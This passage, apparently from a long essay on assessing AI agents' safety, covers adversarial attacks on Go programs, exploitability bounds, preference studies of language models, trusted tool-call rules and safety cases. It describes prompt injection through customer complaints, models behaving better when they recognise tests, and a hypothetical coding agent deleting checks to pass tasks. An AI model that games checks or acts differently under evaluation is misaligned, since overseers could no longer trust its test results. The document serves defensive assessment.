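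The mixed network clearly handles rings better, and it was also stronger in ordinary play. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker, so their result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against a new attack. The vision transformer also did well against the original attacker, but it then lost most of its games to a retrained one.

In July 2026, KataGo's developers announced on its website that the program now supported transformer networks, which they described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. In late August they began switching self-play to them. There seems to be no published test of these networks against an attacker trained to beat them, so it is unclear whether they are still vulnerable.

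### Exploitability

An agent's exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against it beyond the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value is 0 for each side. If an agent plays rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. No opponent can do better, so the agent's exploitability is 0.1.

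A tester who tried only rock and scissors would gain nothing and might conclude that the agent was safe. Any particular attacker therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In Go, perfect play averages 0.5 if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the players take each colour equally often. If an attacker wins 97.3 per cent of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5, apart from sampling error.

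It is alarming that a program that can barely play Go can win 42 per cent of its games against a superhuman one. By the same measure, however, this win rate would not be evidence of a weakness, because a copy of the defender would win 50 per cent. A tester should therefore also report how much compute it took to train the attacker and how well the attacker does against other opponents.

### Upper bounds from equilibrium methods

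Some methods for playing poker can give an upper bound on exploitability. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to play each move a third of the time.

The bound comes from the players' average regret when two copies of a program play many rounds and adjust their policies as they go. A player's average regret is how much more it would have won per round if it had used the best single policy throughout and its opponent's play had stayed the same. Let r be an upper limit on both players' average regret, m the first player's average winnings per round, and v the value of the game to that player.

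1. Against the opponent's average policy, the first player could not have won more than m + r per round with any policy. Some policy guarantees at least v, so v ≤ m + r.
2. The opponent won −m per round on average, and could not have won more than −m + r against the first player's average policy. That policy therefore wins at least m − r against anyone.
3. Since m is at least v − r, the first player's average policy wins at least v − 2r against anyone, so its exploitability is at most 2r.

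If the average regret is at most 0.01 chips per hand, no opponent can gain more than 0.02 chips per hand on average, however much computation they use. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, tracks regret at each decision a player may face. A program built on it later beat professional poker players.

The guarantee is hard to extend to Go. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimization has difficulty with very large numbers of states, and Go has about 10¹⁷² states. Other researchers have approximated an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But when a neural network replaces exact calculation, its errors can make the policy exploitable again. KataGo was exploitable even though it was trained by self-play, and idealised forms of self-play also converge to an equilibrium. Even for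 some poker programs, researchers have had to use a search that gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

An equilibrium policy also doesn't always score the highest. In rock-paper-scissors, it breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game. And the guarantee assumes two players with opposed interests, so it doesn't cover an office robot that has to cooperate with some people while others try to mislead it.

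### Running an adversarial test

The experiments on KataGo suggest the following procedure for an agent without such a guarantee.

1. **Limit what the attacker can do.** An attacker should be able to cause only events that could happen in use. For an office robot, it might control where people stand and what they ask for, but not the strength of the robot's brakes.
2. **Choose its access.** The attacker may see only the agent's actions, query its network, or read its weights. Gray-box access is a sensible minimum if outsiders can obtain a copy of the agent.
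3. **Set a budget.** State it both in absolute terms and as a share of the agent's own training. For a cheaply trained agent, a large share may still be affordable for an attacker.
4. **Start several attackers from different points.** KataGo's developer expects any one attacker to settle on one or two flaws and miss many others. The attack that made KataGo give away two stones came from an early version of an attacker that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster search that finds situations in which an agent fails without training an attacker at all, which could supplement trained attackers.
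5. **Retrain the attackers after every fix.** Testing against the old attacker shows only that the agent has learned to resist that attacker. Include at least one attacker that starts without knowledge of the previous round.
6. **Test at the settings people will use.** An attack that works at 512 visits may fail at 4,096, so a result at one setting may not apply at another.
7. **Report a lower bound.** Give the attacker's win rate with its margin of error, along with its access, its cost and the agent's settings. If every attacker fails, report how much computation they used and whether the same method has broken similar agents.

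Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if there is no point at which an ordinary skilled person could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. None of the defended Go programs met this standard. The check is useful because it identifies failures that are not simply due to the difficulty of the task.

### Beyond Go

Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable setting for defence because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well, since any attack is a way of winning the game. The researchers also knew in advance which attack they had to stop. They argue that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be even harder in open-ended tasks.

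However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play is the cause, agents that learn from more varied opponents or from human behaviour may not share the weakness, although they may have others. Many agents also have no opponent. KataGo's 97 per cent loss rate against the attacker is almost no guide to how often it would blunder against ordinary players. For a robot in an office where nobody wants it to fail, a statistical estimate of how often it fails may matter more than its exploitability. But the robot may still reach states that its value function overestimates, so searching for them is still worthwhile.

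In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), agents attacking and defending simulated robots went through the same cycle, repeatedly revising their methods in response to each other. One attack gave a humanoid robot false reports of its progress towards its goal. The defender had limited how fast the reported progress could rise, so the attacker kept the increase just below that limit. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the robot's mission. With the defences, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those 30 attacks. It also reached its goal in just 14 of 30 runs against the ten attacks that had been harmless without a defence, which suggests that a defence can create new failures.

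Results for language models are more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports on a model trained together with an attacker that learned to write harmful prompts. The researchers then tested the finished model with several automated attacks that adapted to it. Training reduced the success rate of an attack that writes readable prompts, the kind the defence was mainly designed for, from 45 to 7 per cent. It reduced the success rate of another, which can use unreadable strings of characters, from 62 to 25 per cent.

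## Judging the evidence for agents built on language models

Many newer agents are built around a language model. A program sends the model a goal and a record of events so far, and the model writes a reply. The program carries out any tool calls in the reply, such as a web search, a payment or a file edit, then adds the results to the record and repeats the cycle. This design does not require the model to multiply utilities by probabilities. Bounds on performance loss start from an agent's utility estimates, so an assessor must first find out whether a language-model agent has such estimates.

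### Calculating expected utility, or acting as if

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) separates the claim that an agent calculates the expected utility of each action from the claim that it merely acts as if it did. The second claim is enough for predicting behaviour, but it is untestable on its own because any behaviour fits it. Suppose the office robot always delivers the mail before the coffee. It may value mail highly, or it may value coffee highly and expect coffee deliveries to fail. An observer free to choose both the utilities and the probabilities can explain any choice this way. The claim becomes testable only if the same utilities and probabilities must explain many choices.

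Some researchers expect capable agents to become expected-utility maximisers because other agents could exploit them otherwise. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, then pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It now has A again and has lost three pence.

Bales doubts that this pressure is strong enough. Fraudsters usually rely on false information, which also works on a perfectly consistent agent. Consistency takes computation that could improve the agent in other ways. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences of this kind, yet they survive in competitive markets. Bales concludes that the pressure may push agents closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, but not necessarily very close. An assessor therefore has to test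 the agent in question.

### Preferences in forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

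Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the one above, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

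This is evidence of structure in the answers, but a designer would not choose the fitted utilities. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its answers about money also fitted hyperbolic discounting much better than the fixed discount factor that most performance-loss bounds assume. An agent that values a reward n months away at 1/(1 + n) of its size would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, but would choose $1,500 in thirteen months over $1,000 in twelve. A year later it would reverse that second choice, even with no new information.

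In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, so they tested whether preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with each of 30 unrelated outcomes 20 times. A ladder passed against an unrelated outcome if the model chose each version at least as often as the version one step below it.

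Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of these comparisons passed, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. But when asked to choose between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
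| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting a model reason before answering helped in five of these six cases. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both columns. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

The result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Under the strict rule, one small dip fails an entire comparison, even if every other step rises. Ajayi and colleagues also used a more lenient rule, which tests whether a version's position on its ladder helps to predict choices they had held back. About 95 per cent of ladders passed that test. A GLM-4.5 model with only its initial training on text passed just 10.1 per cent of comparisons under the strict rule, but 99 per cent of its ladders passed the lenient one. The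 models' choices clearly respond to improvements but don't reliably keep them in order. Neither score measures the size of the reversals, which an assessor would need to know to put a limit on the utility lost.

### Preferences that don't affect the work

A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

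The entry with the preferred reward won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the reward had no detectable effect. The models could write better entries, since those written with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. The promised outcome also had some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no such promise.

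The experiment measured only the quality of writing, so an agent's preferences could still influence which tool it calls or which plan it follows. But the experiment shows that an assessor can't assume that utilities from a questionnaire govern the agent's work.

### Choices under uncertainty

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models followed the axioms of expected utility more closely when they could reason before answering. They studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When it had to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with stated probabilities, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout was higher. It valued money almost linearly, so it would prefer a 10 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $5. That choice maximises expected money, but it may be wrong for a user who needs $5 for the bus home.

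The model behaved differently when the probabilities were unknown. Tak and colleagues offered it a choice between an even chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds, which they had matched in expected value, and it strongly preferred the even chance. This preference alone doesn't contradict expected utility, since the model might give the unknown bet a less than even chance of winning. It would contradict expected utility if the model also preferred the even chance to the opposite bet, because the model would then have to give both an event and its opposite a probability below one half.

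Instructions to adopt an emotion had large effects. When told to act afraid, the model almost never gambled, and when told to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though the sure amount was worth more. Tak and colleagues used explicit emotional prompts, so a developer whose agent reads other people's messages would need to check whether a customer's angry email has a similar effect.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) proposes a graded measure instead of a pass-or-fail test. In his model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected utility and α is the agent's sensitivity. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random. If the expected utilities of two actions differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with α = 10 chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with α = 50 chooses it 99.3 per cent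 of the time.

In simulations, Helzner could recover α fairly precisely from a realistic number of choices, but not the agent's beliefs and utilities. A higher probability can compensate for a lower utility, so many combinations of beliefs and utilities explain the same choices. Including choices with stated probabilities should in principle determine the utilities, but it narrowed their margin of error by less than 1 per cent for the same number of choices. An assessor may therefore be able to tell that an agent behaves much like a maximiser, but not what it maximises.

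### What a consistency test can establish

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes tests that use everything a finite set of answers implies about consistency. For probabilities, the test looks for a set of bets that would guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose an agent gives a 60 per cent chance to rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance to no rain. Someone sells it a bet on each outcome for 30p, and each bet pays 50p if it wins. The agent pays 60p in total and gets back 50p whatever the weather. The guaranteed loss, here 10p on bets with prizes totalling £1, measures how inconsistent the probabilities are. The loss is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all of them.

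Similar tests exist for choices between bundles of goods and between investments with uncertain returns. If an agent passes one, no further check of the same answers can show that it violated that standard of rationality. Andrews stresses that the answers could still fit absurd beliefs and harmful goals. The tests need no human judgement of which answer is right, which makes them easy to run but unable to detect a dangerous goal.

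If an agent fails a consistency test, that is therefore a reason not to apply an expected-utility bound to it. Applying the bound to an agent that passes still requires its utility function, its value estimates and the error ε, none of which the test provides.

### What the earlier methods need

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a further obstacle. A conventional controller's policy exists before the controller runs, so engineers can inspect it. A language-model agent produces its course of action while it runs, often using tools and in situations that nobody listed in advance. Engineers would therefore have to verify the system that generates policies instead of a single policy.

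Foster acknowledges that the language model is a fixed function once training ends. If the developer also freezes the prompt, the tools and the sampling settings, the rule that maps records to probabilities of replies is fixed too. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible records of only 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that the agent will never encounter. Marzari and colleagues describe the same difficulty for policies with memory. A verifier that can't identify which histories could really happen may report failures that will never occur, or give a bound too loose to use.

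| Method | What it needs | Position for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-loss bound | Value estimates, rewards and transition probabilities for every state | Missing |
| Guarantee for planning by search | A simulator of the task | Available for some software tasks, but not for how people will react |
| Proof about the network | A fixed network and a region of inputs | Weights can stay fixed, but transformers and long texts defeat current tools |
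| Shield | A specification and a world model of whatever it mentions | Available for narrow matters such as payments and file access |
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of actions | Available if people have done the same job often enough |
| Failure rate | Many independent runs that resemble real use | Available, but the agent may recognise a test |
| Adversarial test | Access to the agent and a budget for attacks | Available |

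Most of the missing pieces are those needed to support a claim of near-optimality. An assessor can still get strong evidence about particular harms, because a rule against a harm needs to describe only a small part of the world.

### Rules on tool calls

A model's text affects the outside world only when a program acts on it or a person reads it. Foster proposes putting important rules in a small trusted program between the agent and its tools. Engineers then have to verify only that program, not the language model, much as they can use a shield without verifying the learned policy.

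Suppose a shop's agent answers complaints and can issue refunds. The shop allows at most £50 per refund and £500 per day. The trusted program keeps a total, T, of the day's refunds, and treats each request for an amount x as follows:

1. If x is negative or above £50, refuse.
2. If T + x is above £500, refuse.
3. Otherwise, add x to T and make the payment.

T is zero at the start of the day, and no permitted request can take it above £500. This proves that the limit holds for any sequence of requests, including one that an attacker has dictated. An attacker can dictate requests because a language model processes instructions and information in the same way, so a customer can hide a command in a complaint. Foster calls this weakness control-data ambiguity.

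The proof assumes that the program finishes one request before it starts the next. If it handled a hundred requests at once, it might read T as zero for each of them, and the shop could pay out £5,000. The proof also assumes that no payment can bypass the program. The limit applies to calendar days, so an agent could pay £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after.

Delegation creates another gap. If an agent can start ten helpers, each with its own £500 limit, they can spend £5,000 together, so they need to share a single total limit. Foster considers delegation the central unsolved problem in combining agents, because permissions, budgets and responsibility all have to pass correctly from one agent to the next.

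Some rules also depend on earlier actions. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file. The trusted program can record that the agent has opened a file and from then on allow messages only to that customer. To enforce this rule, the program has to store only one fact, but it also needs a complete list of the ways information can leave. Blocking emails isn't enough if the agent can edit a web page that outsiders read.

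None of these rules ensures that the agent gives refunds to the right people. They may also stop it from doing useful work, for instance when an eleventh customer deserves £50. Foster gives no measurements of how often this would happen, so a developer would have to run the agent with and without the rules and compare the number of tasks it completes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a much more ambitious version of this approach. It combines a mathematical world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

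The refund limit is a tiny example. The world model is a running total, the specification is the £500 limit, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. The proposal aims to provide all three for systems whose actions have much more complicated effects.

Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. He argued that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model this way, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

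Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and that the proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. They add that developers can begin in areas that engineers already model well.

This reply works for some systems, such as the aircraft whose proofs cover any trajectory within stated limits. But a guarantee is harder to achieve when it must cover a wider range of possibilities. The shield kept the office robot in its dock because brake failure was always possible. Similarly, an email agent could be unable to send anything if its model included every way a person might respond.

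The specification is also a problem for language-model agents. "Never refund more than £500 a day" is easy to state precisely, but "never mislead a customer" is not. A developer could train another model to detect misleading messages, but a proof that relied on it would only show that the agent never sends a message the detector would flag. Dickson's objections are therefore strongest against guarantees about people and societies, and much weaker against limits on payments, files or network access.

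### When the agent recognises the test

Developers have to rely on tests for whatever they can't prove about an agent. Tests are weaker evidence if the agent behaves better when it recognises them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, reported on training models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training greatly reduced these actions in tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

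A simple calculation shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of tests. It breaks a rule in 0.1 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 5 per cent of the others. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If the agent never mistakes real use for a test, its rate there is 5 per cent, more than eight times as high.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the agent recognised some of the runs as tests. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 clean runs would normally put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If the agent recognised 2,700 of them as tests, only the other 300 provide direct evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1 per cent. The assessor usually doesn't know which 300. Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but an agent can recognise a test without writing that down.

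A developer can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from records of real use, with the same tools, file names and untidy instructions. They can also compare how often the agent does harmless things, such as asking for confirmation, in tests and in real use. A large difference suggests that the tests aren't representative, but a small one is weaker evidence that they are, because an agent might change only the behaviour that matters.

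Testers also need a fixed rule for scoring agents' work. Suppose a coding agent completes 70 of 100 tasks properly, fails ten and passes the other 20 by deleting the checks that its program would have failed. Its success rate is 90 per cent if the deletions count as successes, 70 per cent if they count as failures and 87.5 per cent if the tester discards those runs. For a safety assessment, the 20 deletions may be the most important result, and only a tester who reads the records will find them. The tester should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish the counts in each category, so that readers can apply a different rule.

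### A safety case for one agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is useful for language-model agents because it can combine proofs about small parts of the system with measurements of the rest. Writing one also makes the developer state the assumptions that connect the proofs to the measurements.

Take the refund agent again. It handles 100 conversations a day, and the shop wants to argue that wrong refunds will cost it an acceptable amount. The main claims might be:

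| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed £50 each or £500 a day | The trusted program's rule | Proved |
| Every refund goes to the card that paid for the order | The trusted program takes the card from the order database and ignores any card number the agent supplies | Proved |
| No payment can bypass the trusted program | An engineer checked that no other program holds the payment password | Assumed, after inspection |
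| The order database is correct | The shop already relies on it | Assumed |
| The reviewers notice at least 95 per cent of wrong refunds | They found all 60 errors that the shop had planted | Measured |
| At most about 0.1 per cent of honest customers' conversations end in a wrong refund | Reviewers found no errors in 3,000 trial conversations | Measured |
| The agent treats real customers as it treated trial customers | The trials copied real complaints | Assumed |
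| Dishonest customers can't easily trick the agent | Hired testers tried for two weeks, and the shop fixed what they found | Measured for those testers, assumed for others |

Both proofs apply to the rules as the engineers wrote them, so the case also depends on whether the program running in the shop matches those rules.

If all the claims hold and every customer is honest, the shop can expect at most about three wrong refunds, or about £150, in a month of 3,000 conversations. The last two claims are the weakest. If either is false, the measured rate no longer applies, but the daily limit still caps the shop's losses at £15,000 in a 30-day month.

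The shop therefore has to decide whether it could survive a loss of £15,000. If so, it can deploy the agent even though the evidence about the agent's behaviour is imperfect. If not, it can lower the daily limit, which would mean refusing honest customers more often, or ask an employee to approve refunds once the day's total reaches £200.

The case covers only the cost of refunds. An agent could satisfy every line of the table and still insult customers or give dangerous advice about a faulty heater. Each of those harms needs its own claims. Most of them can't be covered by a simple rule on tool calls, so the shop would have to rely on tests and on people reading a sample of the conversations.

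The shop should also say in advance what would overturn each assumption. A payment in the bank's records that the trusted program never approved would show that something had bypassed it. A rise in complaints about wrong refunds would cast doubt on the trials. If the supplier replaces the language model with a new version, the shop has to repeat every measurement of the agent's behaviour, but the proof of the daily limit still holds because it does not depend on the model.
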